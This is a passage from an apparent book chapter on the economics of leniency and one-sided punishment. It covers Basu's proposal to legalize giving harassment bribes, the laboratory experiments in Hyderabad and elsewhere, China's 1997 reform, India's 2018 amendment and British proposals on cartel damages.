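Clemens and Rau (2019), in *Do discriminatory leniency policies fight hard‐core cartels?*, designed an experiment in which several ringleaders could emerge. Players rarely reported their cartels. When everyone could receive leniency, 63 per cent as many cartels formed as when no one could. Under two versions of a rule that excluded ringleaders, the figures were 80 and 86 per cent. The rule apparently reassured other members more than it deterred ringleaders. This evidence favours letting ringleaders apply for leniency, though excluding them might work better in large cartels, where many other members could still report.

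### Paying the player who reports

A whistleblower reward made cartels almost impossible to sustain. Players in Stockholm and Rome formed 120 cartels when a sole reporter could collect his partner's fine, and 118 ended with a report in the first round. Another was reported a round later. In the last one, neither player reported during the seven rounds that remained of their match. Average prices were lower than under any of the other three rules.

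Pairs nevertheless formed cartels slightly more often with a reward than with immunity alone. Many players seem to have proposed a cartel so that they could betray their partner and collect the partner's fine. Apesteguia and colleagues had suspected the same motive when their bonus failed to deter cartels. But pairs formed cartels that charged high prices for at least one round only 1.7 per cent of the time with a reward, compared with 5.3 per cent with immunity alone.

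The reward was large enough for two partners to take turns reporting each other at no cost on average, since each would collect as much in fines as he paid. No pair did so, but they could exchange only prices and so had no way to arrange it. Bigoni and colleagues suspect that freer communication might change the result. An authority can prevent the scheme by keeping the reward well below the fines the other members pay.

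### What the students had at stake

Participants in Stockholm and Rome earned about €25 on average for a session of about two hours. A fine of 200 points cost them €1, and the heavy fine in the later sessions cost €5. Students may take more risks with such sums than a manager would with his firm's money, or may betray a stranger for a profit a manager would think too small.

The laboratory fines also stayed the same however long a cartel had lasted, whereas real penalties often grow with its duration. Bigoni and colleagues doubt that managers would report at their own expense as readily as students did, because a conviction can also disqualify managers from running a company.

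The larger difference is that nobody in the laboratory could hurt players who reported, except by refusing to cooperate with them in later rounds. Those players could not lose their jobs, face their victims in court or meet their former partners in the street. Hinloopen and Soetevent charged participants only 25 cents for reporting, to represent lawyers' fees and paperwork.

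## The proposal to punish bribe-takers but not bribe-givers

One-sided punishment, unlike leniency, spares the payer of a bribe whether or not he reports it. The best-known proposal for it came in March 2011 from Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to the Indian government. In *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, Basu (2011) argued that India should legalize paying what he called harassment bribes, which officials demand for something the payer is legally entitled to. For example, a tax officer may hold back a refund until the taxpayer gives him cash, or a railway clerk may want a bribe for an ordinary ticket.

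India's Prevention of Corruption Act of 1988 set the same penalty for giving and taking a bribe, six months to five years in prison. One section protected payers who testified against an official, but a 2008 ruling limited it to those who had paid unwillingly and to trap the official, so ordinary citizens could hardly rely on it. Basu wanted to remove the payer's penalty and double the official's, keeping the total the same. The official would also have to return the bribe once a court had established that he took it.

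### The game under the old law and the new

Suppose the exporter in the customs clerk example now has genuine papers and is entitled to his stamp. As before, the stamp is worth 200 to him, the bribe is 50, the chance of discovery is one in ten and each man faces a fine of 100. Basu's law would raise the clerk's fine to 200 and abolish the exporter's.

1. The clerk demands 50 and makes it clear that there will be no stamp without it.
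2. The exporter pays.
3. The clerk stamps the papers.
4. The exporter reports the bribe or stays silent.

The table shows each man's average outcome. The clerk forfeits the bribe if a court convicts him, and the exporter keeps the stamp whatever happens. A simplifying assumption is that the exporter gets his 50 back only if he reports the bribe under the new law.

| | Exporter, old law | Clerk, old law | Exporter, new law | Clerk, new law |
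|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe and stamp, nobody reports | 140 | 35 | 150 | 25 |
| Bribe and stamp, exporter reports | 50 | −100 | 200 | −200 |
| No bribe, clerk stamps anyway | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| No bribe, no stamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the old law the exporter does better by staying silent, so the clerk can safely demand the money. Under the new law the exporter gains 50 by reporting. The clerk can foresee this, and since he would lose 200 if reported, he does best not to ask. According to LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture* (2015), Basu called this reasoning very elementary "subgame perfection", the game theorist's term for working backwards from the last move and ignoring threats that nobody would carry out.

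Until the clerk stamps the papers, both men want the deal to go through. If the exporter reported the bribe after paying but before getting the stamp, he would recover his 50, but his goods would still be stuck at the port. Once he has the stamp, he needs nothing more from the clerk and gains by reporting him. Basu expects payers to prepare for this by secretly photographing the handover or noting the numbers on the banknotes.

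The official also has to know the rules before he takes the money. Basu therefore rejects a pardon for people who have already paid. It would come too late to deter any official and would encourage others to hope for pardons too. He concedes that more people would be willing to pay bribes if paying were legal, but he thinks this would matter little because a bribe also needs a willing taker.

Dufwenberg and Spagnolo (2014) modelled the argument formally in *Legalizing Bribe Giving* and found a gap in it. An official who no longer dares to take a bribe may not do the work either. If stamping papers is a nuisance and nobody checks whether the clerk does it, he will refuse the bribe and leave the papers unstamped. The new law then ends bribery, but the exporter gets nothing instead of coming away with 140 as before.

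The outcome is better if the clerk runs some risk by refusing to do his job. Say the chance of a reprimand or dismissal is as bad for him as losing 20. If he dealt with only one exporter, he would stamp the papers without a bribe, because he would gain nothing by refusing and would run that risk. But other exporters hear how he behaves, and once he has stamped for nothing, nobody will pay him again. He therefore refuses anyone who doesn't pay, as long as his future bribes are worth more to him than 20. Under Basu's law he has no future bribes to protect, so he stamps the papers and takes nothing. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo consider this case the most realistic.

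In their model the clerk meets a new exporter each time. Basu himself doubted that the law would work as well on people who deal with the same officials regularly, or on agents who arrange bribes for others. An exporter who ships goods every month would get 50 back by reporting, but the clerk's colleagues could then hold up his later shipments. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo find that the law may deter nobody when both sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, and that only stronger incentives, such as large rewards, might break the relationship.

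### Harassment bribes and collusive bribes

Basu did not want to give full immunity to people who pay collusive bribes, which buy an advantage to which the payer has no right. After such a case the payer may still hold what he bought, such as a public contract, and the state has to decide what to do about it. Basu left the details to further study, but he was inclined to punish the official more heavily than the payer even here. The official sells what he is supposed to protect, and a lighter penalty would give the payer more reason to cooperate with the courts.

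Dufwenberg and Spagnolo conclude, surprisingly, that one-sided punishment may suit collusive bribes better. If a clerk stops stamping papers because he no longer dares to take bribes, this harms exporters with genuine papers, but it is what the public wants if the papers are false. However, a briber has no reason to report if he loses what he paid for, and no government could let a builder keep a contract he had bought. They suggest a reward that makes up for the loss. It has to match only what the favour was worth to the briber, such as the builder's expected profit, which may be tiny compared with the harm done by an unsafe school. For an illegal driving licence, the reward would be about the cost of taking lessons and getting the licence properly.

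They assume that the bribe and the favour change hands at the same moment. Buccirossi and Spagnolo showed that when one side has to act first, a payer's threat to report can also help a collusive deal go through.

If only harassment bribes are legal to pay, someone has to distinguish them from other bribes. Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, complained that Basu did not discuss how the courts would do this. The journalist P. Sainath, in a column from *The Hindu* reprinted by the Morung Express, asked what would happen if a company in India's 2G telecoms scandal claimed that it had felt entitled to its share of the airwaves and had paid only harassment bribes to get it.

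Dufwenberg and Spagnolo avoid the question by assuming that a separate office has already certified the applicant. In practice, the same official may decide both whether someone qualifies and how long he waits. An exporter missing one form might pay the clerk both to speed things up and to overlook the missing form. A payer who can't predict how a court would classify his bribe has less reason to report it, just as American companies had little reason to confess before immunity became automatic in 1993.

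The law may also affect which kind of bribe people pay, because an exporter can often choose whether to put his papers in order. If the clerk charges 50 even for genuine papers, the exporter gains less from being honest. Ending harassment could therefore lead more people to follow the rules. But if the law fails to end it and harassment bribes grow, cheating becomes more attractive. Dillon and Oak (2015), in *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous*, found mixed results in a model where the parties determine the type of bribe. In one case, Basu's law reduced even the bribes it did not cover.

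A later model, in *Can asymmetric punishment deter endogenous bribery*, is less favourable to the proposal. If bribery investigations are independent of checks on whether people follow the rules, one-sided punishment either makes no difference or increases collusive bribery. It can help only if discovering a bribe also makes officials more likely to discover the broken rule, and if both kinds of payer report.

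### Payers who stay silent

Basu's argument depends on payers coming forward. Dreze, also an economist, pointed out that a citizen can refuse to pay, pay and report, or pay and say nothing. Basu's law makes reporting more attractive, but it also makes paying and saying nothing safer and easier on the conscience. Bribery could therefore increase if the courts are slow and the police hostile.

Dreze's example is a person who wants a telephone line. Suppose the line is worth 70 to her, the bribe is 50, and reporting would cost her 80 in legal fees, lost time and harassment. Under the old law she also faces an average fine of 10, and breaking the law troubles her as much as losing another 15. Paying would leave her 5 worse off, so she refuses. Under Basu's law the fine disappears, and so does her guilt if she feels guilty only about breaking the law. She now gains 20 by paying. She doesn't report,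 because it would cost her 80 to recover 50.

Dufwenberg and Spagnolo checked this objection in their model and found that it holds only if reporting costs more than the bribe, in which case Basu's law would not have deterred the official anyway. This narrows the objection but does not remove it, since harassment bribes are probably most common where the courts are weak. However, a rise in the number of bribes may overstate the harm, because the woman in the example now has the telephone she was entitled to, which she went without when she obeyed the old law.

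The official can also adjust his price. If it costs the exporter 30 to report, the clerk can safely ask for anything just below 30. The law then reduces the bribe from 50 to 29 but doesn't end it. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo add that an experienced official who can judge how hard reporting would be for each person will ask for more from those who would find it hardest, who are likely to be the poor.

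Police who take bribes are a worse problem. The exporter would pay them up to 50 for a conviction, the amount he would recover. The clerk would pay up to 250 for an acquittal, because he would otherwise lose the bribe and a fine of 200. He will outbid the exporter unless the police want more than 200 extra to risk lying. Doubling his fine, which Basu intended as a deterrent, makes him willing to pay more to escape it. Basu mentioned in a footnote that a corrupt official might bribe whoever caught him, and thought a fuller analysis would have to deal with this.

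Some payers would stay silent even if the courts were good. Knowledge at Wharton's *Interrupting the Dark Dance of Bribery* quotes Paramjit S. Bawa, the chairman of Transparency International India, who thought a payer would never take action if both sides were happy with the deal. Basu's answer is to refund the bribe, because a payer who is content with what he got would still like his money back. This works only if the money is worth the trouble of recovering it, so small bribes are the hardest to deter this way.

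### Law and conscience

Dreze's other main objection concerns how the law affects people's sense of right and wrong. If legalising the payment of bribes makes it seem less wrong, more people will pay them. If it doesn't, few who pay will want to report it, because reporting would draw attention to their own bad conduct. He acknowledged that the refund gives them a motive to report, but thought it made the proposal even less realistic.

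Basu regards the payer as a victim. In a later book, excerpted in Scroll.in, he argues that the law should distinguish between the perpetrator of a crime and someone virtually compelled to take part. Dreze objected that a person who pays gives up his duty to resist on behalf of others in his position and gains an advantage over those who cannot or will not pay. Each description fits some payers. A woman who needs a ration card to feed her children has little opportunity to resist, while a company with a legal department has much more.

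Dreze also disliked a law that relies on people betraying their partners. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo reply that this objection treats loyalty between criminals as equal to loyalty between honest citizens. Their reply is convincing for harassment bribes, where the payer owes the official nothing. How people would feel about paying is harder to predict. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo mention that a citizen may now refuse to pay because he is outraged at having to break the law to get something that is already his, and that legalising the payment might lessen his outrage and make him more willing to pay.

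### Larger demands and false accusations

Sainath predicted that officials would ask for larger bribes to make up for the added risk, especially for scarce goods such as places in good schools. Popov (2017), in *On Basu's Proposal*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, higher expected fines lead officials to charge more, and payers who face lower fines may be willing to pay more.

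In Basu's game, by contrast, no bribe is large enough to cover the official's risk, because every payer reports and gets the bribe back. A larger bribe can cover the risk only if many payers stay silent. If one payer in five reported him successfully, the clerk would need a bribe of 50 to break even. If half did, he would need 200, which is all the stamp is worth to the exporter. A larger bribe also means a larger refund, which makes payers more likely to report. Sainath's prediction is therefore most plausible in the places that worried Dreze, where reporting is expensive and seldom succeeds.

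Basu admitted that his law would expose officials to blackmail and false charges, and proposed heavier penalties for both. Blackmail by someone who really paid a bribe is perhaps the lesser worry. If a clerk knows that the exporter can pay him 50 and later demand 150 for his silence, he has one more reason to refuse the bribe. Honest officials are in a worse position, because an applicant they rightly turned down might invent a bribe in revenge. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo note that people could also use false reports to get rid of a strict official. Heavy penalties for false accusation would discourage this, but they would also frighten a genuine payer who has no photograph and fears that the court won't believe him.

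### Immunity only for those who report

Dufwenberg and Spagnolo propose a change taken from antitrust leniency. Paying a harassment bribe would remain illegal, but a payer who reported it would escape the fine and get his money back. This conditional immunity removes the advantage that Basu's law gives to people who pay and say nothing. If the woman who wants a telephone paid in silence, she would still face the average fine of 10 and her conscience, so she would still refuse to pay.

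Conditional immunity also gives payers a stronger reason to report. Under Basu's law, the exporter gains only the refund by reporting, while conditional immunity also removes his risk of a fine. He therefore reports a bribe of 50 whenever reporting costs him less than 60, compared with less than 50 under Basu's law.

This difference can determine whether bribery continues. Suppose reporting costs the exporter 30, and the clerk faces a fine of 200 under either law. The clerk needs a bribe of at least 22 to make up for the one in ten chance that the police discover the bribe unaided. Under Basu's law the exporter stays silent about any bribe below 30, so a bribe of 25 is acceptable to both. Under conditional immunity he stays silent only if the bribe is below 20, which is too little for the clerk, so the bribery stops.

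The drawback is that the exporter is guilty when he walks into the police station, whereas under Basu's law he would be innocent. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo think this could make it easier for the police to harass him. In the example, conditional immunity loses its advantage if this raises the cost of reporting by more than 10. Conditional immunity also does nothing to stop officials from retaliating or police from selling acquittals.

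They also consider giving immunity to whichever side reports first, as in cartel cases. However, *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (2026) finds in a model of a Chinese reform that giving leniency to both sides can weaken the incentive to report.

### When bribery stops and when only the price changes

Basu later returned to his proposal with Karna Basu and Tito Cordella, and they reached more cautious conclusions than his original prediction of a sharp fall in bribery. In their model, an official and a citizen bargain over the size of the bribe, and reporting is costly and doesn't always succeed. If the official and citizen expect a report, they can adjust the bribe to allow for it.

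When nobody can report, the division of the penalty changes only the size of the bribe, because the clerk and the exporter bargain over it. If they split the gain equally, and the stamp is worth 200 and their average fines add up to 20, they share 180 under either law. When each man faces a fine of 100, a bribe of 100 leaves them both with 90. The bribe has to rise to 110 to leave them both with 90 when the clerk faces the whole 200.

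Basu and colleagues find that when the citizen can report, switching to one-sided punishment eliminates bribery only if reporting puts little burden on the citizen and the stakes are low. If bribery persists, more than one size of bribe may be possible. A simplified example, in which only half of all reports lead to a conviction, suggests why both conditions matter. A bribe can survive because it is too small to be worth reporting, or because it is so large that the clerk accepts the risk of a report. The table gives the bribes that would leave neither man worse off than if they made no deal.

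| | Reporting costs the exporter 30 | Reporting costs the exporter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp worth 200 | 22 to 60, or 200 to 340 | 200 to 390 |
| Stamp worth 100 | 22 to 60 | None |

If reporting costs 30, the exporter won't report a bribe of 60 or less, because he has only an even chance of getting it back. Cheap reporting rules out these small bribes. The exporter will certainly report a bribe of 200 or more, but the clerk will still take it, because he keeps it half the time and that is enough to cover his fine. The exporter may even pay more than the stamp is worth, since he has an even chance of a refund. Only a low value for the stamp rules out these large bribes, because they are then not worth paying.

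The government can do more to make bribes easier to report than to change the value of a stamp. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo describe a scheme in the Jhang district of Pakistan, where the official Zubair Bhatti made the clerks who handled land transfers give him the phone numbers of buyers and sellers every day. He called some of these buyers and sellers at random to ask whether anyone had demanded a bribe. After one clerk faced charges, people reported a sudden improvement in service.

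## Evidence on sparing the bribe-giver

Basu predicted that payers who face no penalty would report bribes, and that officials who foresaw this would stop demanding them. A laboratory experiment in India supports this prediction for harassment bribes, as long as the officials cannot retaliate. An experiment on collusive bribes provides evidence against sparing the payer. China spared some payers in 1997, but it changed too many other rules at the same time for the reform to be a fair test.

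### Harassment bribes in the laboratory

Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, recruited 360 students from three universities in Hyderabad, half to play officials and half to play citizens. Each official dealt with one citizen, once, and neither learned who the other was. The experimenters referred openly to officials and bribes in the instructions because they wanted the students to react as they might to a real demand. In a survey afterwards, 55 per cent of the students said they had paid a bribe for a household, financial or educational service.

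If the official asked for no bribe, he and the citizen each earned 500 rupees. If he asked for one, he could name any multiple of 10 rupees up to 200, and both players lost 50 rupees to represent the harm that corruption does. The citizen could then refuse, pay and stay silent, or pay and report him. Refusing left her with only 50 rupees. A lottery decided whether the authorities convicted the official, with a 5 per cent chance if she stayed silent and a 40 per cent chance if she reported him. The experimenters based the 40 per cent figure on Indian crime records. A convicted official lost the bribe and paid a fine of 250 rupees.

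The experimenters divided the students equally among four sets of rules. Under equal punishment, a conviction cost the citizen 250 rupees too. Under one-sided punishment, she paid no fine and got her bribe back. The third set added revenge. An official who escaped conviction after a report could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. The fourth allowed revenge but removed the refund.

| | Equal punishment | Payer spared | Payer spared, revenge possible | Payer spared, revenge possible, no refund |
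|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who demanded a bribe | 37.8% | 24.4% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Average demand, in rupees | 152 | 135 | 149 | 148 |
| Citizens' decisions to pay and report | 25% | 59% | 42% | No clear difference from 25% |

Sparing the payer more than doubled reporting, and the share of decisions to pay in silence fell from 58 to 19 per cent. The effect on officials is less certain. The share who demanded a bribe fell from 37.8 to 24.4 per cent, but with 45 officials under each set of rules, that is a drop from 17 to 11, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. The experimenters left the official's fine unchanged to isolate the effect of sparing the payer. Basu's full proposal, which would also double that fine, might have deterred more officials.

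The reporting rates also mostly describe demands that no official made, because each citizen wrote down in advance what she would do about every possible demand from 10 to 200 rupees. Citizens were more willing to report large bribes than small ones under all four sets of rules. Even when reporting a small bribe would have earned them money, they often paid it quietly, perhaps because a modest demand seemed fair. The demands officials actually made were large on average, so citizens probably reported more of those than the table suggests.

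The experiment did not support two of the objections to Basu's proposal. Sainath had predicted larger demands, but the average demand did not rise when the law spared the payer. Dreze had feared that people would come to see paying as acceptable if it were legal, but citizens refused in roughly a fifth of decisions under either law. However, the experiment was a weak test of Dreze's point. A citizen who refused a demand for 150 rupees ended up with 50 rupees instead of about 300, so only people with firm principles would refuse under either law. The experiment did not test whether the law affects people with milder scruples, who might refuse if they would lose less money by refusing.

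### When the official can take revenge

The possibility of revenge undid much of the improvement. *Kicking Back on Kickbacks* (Jain 2012), by one of the experimenters, shows that citizens reported in 42 per cent of cases when officials could retaliate, compared with 59 per cent when they could not. Officials went back to demanding bribes exactly as often as under equal punishment. Like the earlier fall, this rise comes from a difference of six officials and is just as uncertain, but the drop in reporting is well established.

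Revenge cost the officials 50 rupees and gained them nothing, since they would never meet the citizen again. Even so, 44 per cent chose it in the version with a refund and 33 per cent in the version without. The next table shows what a citizen could expect to earn on average, at those rates, after a demand for 150 rupees.

| | Pay and say nothing | Pay and report | Gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
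| Equal punishment | 295 | 260 | −35 |
| Payer spared | 308 | 360 | 52 |
| Payer spared, revenge possible | 308 | 320 | 13 |
| Payer spared, revenge possible, no refund | 300 | 270 | −30 |

Citizens reported most often where reporting paid best and least often where it lost them money. They could only guess how vengeful officials would be, but they seem to have guessed fairly well. For a demand below about 113 rupees, the expected cost of revenge exceeded the expected refund, so a citizen who cared only about money would have kept quiet even though the law exempted her from punishment.

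Abbink and colleagues draw a different lesson from the version without refunds, where citizens behaved much as they did in the version with both revenge and refunds. They conclude that governments may not need to return bribes, since people report mainly out of conviction. Some citizens certainly did, since a quarter of decisions under equal punishment were to report at a loss, much as cheated players in the cartel experiments reported their partners out of anger. But reporting without a refund was not clearly more common than under equal punishment, which suggests that the refund matters. The refund is also the part of Basu's proposal that governments would find hardest to carry out, because few payers can prove how much they paid.

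Officials had good reason to adjust their demands to the rules. When the law spared the payer and nobody could retaliate, a demand of any size earned an official less on average than asking for nothing. Under each of the other three sets of rules, demanding the full 200 rupees would have earned him the most.

Revenge may be a greater danger outside the laboratory. A real official meets the same citizens again, has colleagues who can help him, and warns others by punishing one informant. He can also hurt her in more ways than by taking some of her earnings from an experiment. But revenge was possible in the experiment only when a report had failed, which happened 60 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of reports led to a conviction, the citizen's expected gain from reporting a bribe of 150 rupees would rise from 13 rupees to about 99, because she would get her money back more often and face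 an angry official who had kept his job less often. Courts that convict reliably may therefore protect informants about as well as special rules for protecting them.

The students could not accuse an honest official, so the experiment doesn't show how many false reports one-sided punishment would encourage. Basu and his critics both worried about such reports.

### Collusive bribes

Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016), in *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, suspected that sparing the payer of a collusive bribe would do harm by helping him enforce the deal. They tested this in Bonn and Shanghai with a game in which a citizen could offer a bribe and an official could decide in the citizen's favour in return. According to Abbink and colleagues, corrupt exchanges became more frequent when the law spared the payer.

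This fits Buccirossi and Spagnolo's argument that immunity makes a payer's threat to report believable. Immunity may also have made citizens more willing to offer bribes, and either effect could increase the number of corrupt exchanges. Schikora's finding that whistleblowing can stabilise corrupt deals gives some support to the first explanation.

*Corruption and Asymmetric Sanctions* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2023), the working paper that became *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption*, models payers and officials who deal with each other repeatedly, and its results are slightly less discouraging. If the law spares a payer who reports, and returns his bribe but takes away the illegal favour, collusive bribery remains possible in exactly the same circumstances as when the law punishes both sides. A payer who is getting what he wants has no reason to report, and one who reports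 ends up with nothing. Bribery becomes much harder to sustain if the law also compensates him for most of the favour he gives up.

The evidence therefore favours one-sided punishment for harassment bribes, where officials cannot easily take revenge and payers get their money back. It does not support this approach for collusive bribes unless the law adds a reward large enough to replace what the payer loses by reporting. In the Stockholm and Rome experiment, rewards broke up almost every cartel, but the players kept what they had already earned from colluding, while a builder who reported a bribe would lose his contract.

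### China's reform of 1997

In 1997 China decriminalized paying an official for something the payer was entitled to. In a 2012 *Financial Times* post, which Perrotta Berlin and colleagues reprint, the lawyer Xingxing Li argued that China had tried Basu's idea long before he proposed it, and that it had failed because payers still didn't report the bribes.

Perrotta Berlin and colleagues dispute that China tried Basu's idea. He wanted to double the penalty for officials, but the Chinese reform reduced it. For example, the heaviest range of sentences had applied to bribes of 50,000 yuan or more, and the reform raised that threshold to 100,000. The reform also offered leniency to officials who took bribes of up to 10,000 yuan if they confessed, showed remorse and returned the money, even after the payer had reported them. People who paid collusive bribes could get leniency for a bribe of any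 size, but only if they confessed before an investigation began.

Leniency for a reported official matters because he may then keep his job. Suppose the exporter has genuine papers, ships goods every month and pays the clerk 50 each time for a stamp worth 200. If he reports the clerk, he recovers 50. If the clerk keeps his job and refuses to stamp the next month's papers, the exporter loses the 150 he would have gained from that shipment. If the clerk goes to prison, his replacement may not know about the report.

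In the model, this difference determines whether bribery can continue indefinitely. It cannot under Basu's law, because the bribe-giver would report each new official, but it can under the Chinese law if both sides care enough about their future dealings. The result for Basu's law depends on new officials not knowing what happened to their predecessors. If officials warn each other about informants, as they probably would in a small customs office, bribery can survive under Basu's law too.

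To study the reform's effect, Perrotta Berlin and colleagues compiled corruption convictions from 1988 to 2010, adjusted for population. The number fell suddenly by about 30 per cent around 1997 and did not recover. A statistical test that did not assume the year of the break also placed it in 1997. Part of the drop could be due to a change of source, because the figures before 1998 came from printed provincial reports and the later ones from national statistics available online. But a significant drop remained among the six provinces that reported every year, and a smaller one in national figures.

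As with cartels, a fall in convictions could mean less crime or less detection. Miller's method for separating the two does not help here. Convictions should have jumped first if detection had improved, or recovered after the drop if detection had got worse, but they did neither. Perrotta Berlin and colleagues suggest that bribery adjusts faster than price-fixing, because a cartel takes time to form and collapse, while a clerk can start or stop asking for money the day the law changes.

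They therefore looked at individual trials, using a random sample of 171 bribery cases from two Chinese legal databases. The cases were tried between 1986 and 2010 and involved 255 defendants.

| | Before the reform (105 defendants) | After the reform (150 defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Accused of taking a bribe, not giving one | 86% | 73% |
| Case involved a harassment bribe | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Court granted leniency | 37% | 64% |
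| Average bribe, adjusted for inflation | 486,000 yuan | 1,306,000 yuan |
| Death sentence | 18% | 9% |

The smallest bribes almost disappeared from the courts after 1997, and the officials tried for collusive bribes held higher ranks than before. Perrotta Berlin and colleagues conclude that the authorities had largely stopped pursuing petty bribery, and that the government probably meant to tolerate it. They suggest the government may have wanted to keep business moving, save money or concentrate on larger crimes.

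Their explanation is plausible, but the trials do not prove it. Courts would also see fewer small bribes if people were paying fewer of them. The researchers reject that possibility mainly because the share of harassment bribes did not fall significantly. But the sample contains only about 13 such cases from each period, too few to detect anything but a very large change. The new law could also have kept small cases out of court even if investigators worked as hard as before. It raised the limit below which officials could receive only an administrative penalty, if the case was not serious, from 2,000 to 5,000 yuan.

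Legalising the payment of harassment bribes probably explains little of the fall by itself. Such payments made up less than 1 per cent of the trials of bribe-givers before the reform, so there were few prosecutions for the new rule to remove.

An earlier working paper by Perrotta Berlin, Spagnolo and Qin, *Leniency, Asymmetric Punishment and Corruption*, also used a random sample of corruption trials but put more emphasis on revenge. It concluded that leniency for reported officials had probably discouraged payers from reporting by making it easier for those officials to retaliate. This fits the Hyderabad experiment, where the threat of revenge reduced reporting. But the court files don't show how many payers considered reporting and decided against it, so the link between revenge and the fall in convictions comes from theory.

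Li raised another problem for any law limited to harassment bribes. In 1999 China's highest court and prosecution service counted a benefit as improper only if the law or government policy expressly forbade it. By 2008 they also counted an advantage in bidding for contracts. A builder who had paid an official to stop ignoring his tender might therefore have thought himself innocent and later found himself guilty. Chinese agencies also had wide discretion over what applicants were entitled to, so a payer who wanted to report an official might need that official's own agency to confirm that the payer had done nothing wrong.

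### Heavier penalties and a seven-day limit

In November 2015 China moved back towards punishing both sides, introducing heavier penalties, including for people who pay bribes, and restricting leniency. According to Perrotta Berlin, Spagnolo and Qin, this was partly a response to the view that the 1997 rules had not helped. In theory, the effect on reporting depends on who lost the leniency. Payers should be more willing to come forward if reported officials lost it, because fewer of those officials would keep their jobs and be able to retaliate, but removing it for payers would restore the shared guilt that had kept them silent.

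Conviction counts are a poor guide to which effect was stronger, because the change came during President Xi Jinping's anticorruption campaign. Perrotta Berlin and Spagnolo (2015) describe the campaign in a policy brief as sweeping and highly publicised. Such a campaign can raise the number of convictions regardless of the leniency rules. It can also frighten officials into taking fewer bribes, which would later reduce convictions.

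India, where Basu made his proposal, chose a form of conditional immunity. Its 2018 amendment to the Prevention of Corruption Act makes paying a bribe an offence but exempts a person who was compelled to pay and reports it within seven days. This rule is close to the change that Dufwenberg and Spagnolo suggested. Someone who pays a collusive bribe cannot claim he was compelled, so he gains no new threat against a dishonest clerk. The seven-day limit also shortens the time in which a payer could blackmail an official by threatening to report him.

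The amendment has no direct counterpart in the Hyderabad experiment, which, when it spared the payer, did so whether or not she reported. The amendment's effect would also be hard to detect in official figures. It applied to the whole country at once, leaving no region under the old law for comparison, and a rise in reports could mean either that payers felt safer or that officials were demanding more bribes. Regular surveys that ask people whether they have paid a bribe would be more informative, because the answers don't depend on anyone reporting the bribe or on a court convicting the official.

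The Indian rule could discourage reporting because a payer has to be confident that the authorities will accept that he was compelled. If a clerk only hinted that an exporter's papers might take a long time, the exporter may be unsure whether that counts as compulsion. If it doesn't, he would be confessing to an offence by reporting the bribe.

The deadline creates another difficulty, because the clerk controls when the exporter gets his stamp. Suppose the exporter pays 50 on a Monday and the clerk stamps the papers on the Tuesday of the following week. During the seven days in which the exporter could safely report, he is still waiting for a stamp worth 200 and doesn't want to anger the clerk. By the time he has it, his exemption has expired, and reporting to recover his 50 would expose him to a fine of 100. From the eighth day both men are liable again, as they were under the old law. The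 legislature could prevent this by counting the seven days from delivery of the service instead of from payment.

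## What a reporter still stands to lose or gain

Even if India counted the seven days from delivery, an exporter who reported the clerk would have to send his next shipment through the same customs office. Exempting him from punishment wouldn't change that, and officials and economists disagree about how much more the law should do. Some want to spare reporters other losses, protect them from revenge or pay them. Others think the present exemptions are enough, or that extending them would harm the victims of the crime.

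### Compensation for a cartel's victims

A cartel member with immunity pays no fine, but its customers can still sue it for follow-on damages. The customers rely on the authority's finding that the cartel was unlawful, so a company that confesses helps them sue it. In Britain the risk has grown since 2015, when the law began to let one representative sue on behalf of every affected customer who doesn't opt out. According to the Department for Business and Trade, claimants have sought tens of billions of pounds in such cases, though not only from cartels.

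British law already partly protects the first company to report a cartel. Normally a victim can claim its whole loss from any one member of the cartel. A company with immunity has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, unless other victims can't get full compensation from the other members. Claimants also can't use the company's confession as evidence.

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, proposed going further in its *Opt-out collective actions regime review*. A company would owe no damages at all if it was the first to report a cartel and the CMA had no investigation open. Victims would claim from the other members instead. A court could withdraw the protection if those members couldn't pay in full, for example because all of them were insolvent.

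Suppose the council can claim damages of 40 from each of the two builders on top of the fine of 100. If the first to report still has to pay his own 40, reporting is the better choice only if he thinks his partner is more than 67 per cent likely to report, up from 37.5 per cent without damages. If the first to report pays no damages and his partner owes the whole 80, the threshold falls to about 14 per cent. A builder who waits then risks paying his partner's share as well as his own, so damages encourage reporting instead of discouraging it.

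The European Commission opposes the idea. In a speech reported in a Mondaq briefing, its cartel chief, Maria Jaspers, objected that full protection would restrict victims' compensation. She also said that the Commission often needs several applicants to prove a case, and that a "larger carrot" for the first could "chill the interest" of the rest. She thinks the Commission's recent improvements to leniency and its own investigations already give companies enough reason to confess.

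The objection about victims is weak when the other members can pay, because victims can recover everything from them. When the others can't pay, the court's power to withdraw protection would help victims but make the offer less certain. A company deciding whether to confess can't know if the other members will still be solvent when the claims reach court years later. Similar uncertainty discouraged American companies from confessing before 1993.

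Jaspers's point about later applicants is stronger. In the example, the second builder would owe 80 instead of 40 if the authority proved its case, so he would have more reason to fight the case than to cooperate. An authority that can convict on one company's evidence might accept that risk, but one that needs several confessions might lose cases.

British companies may have become less willing to come forward. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that applications from companies that were first to report, before any investigation, fell by about 62 per cent, from an average of 21 a year in 2014–16 to eight in 2022–24. In the OECD's figures, leniency applications of all kinds were only about a third below their 2015 level in 2022–24, so something particular to Britain may have contributed. The growth of collective claims fits the timing, but the figures can't show that it was the cause.

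Clifford Chance's *The UK Government's Proposed Competition Law Reforms* (2026) reports that the British government has taken up the CMA's proposal. The government opened a consultation on 17 July 2026 and asked for responses by 25 September, according to BCLP's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026). Mayer Brown want the protection to cover directors and employees too. Parliament would still have to legislate, and the protection would cover only claims in Britain, so it would do less for a member of an international cartel like the truck makers'.

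### Revenge and the Italian mafias

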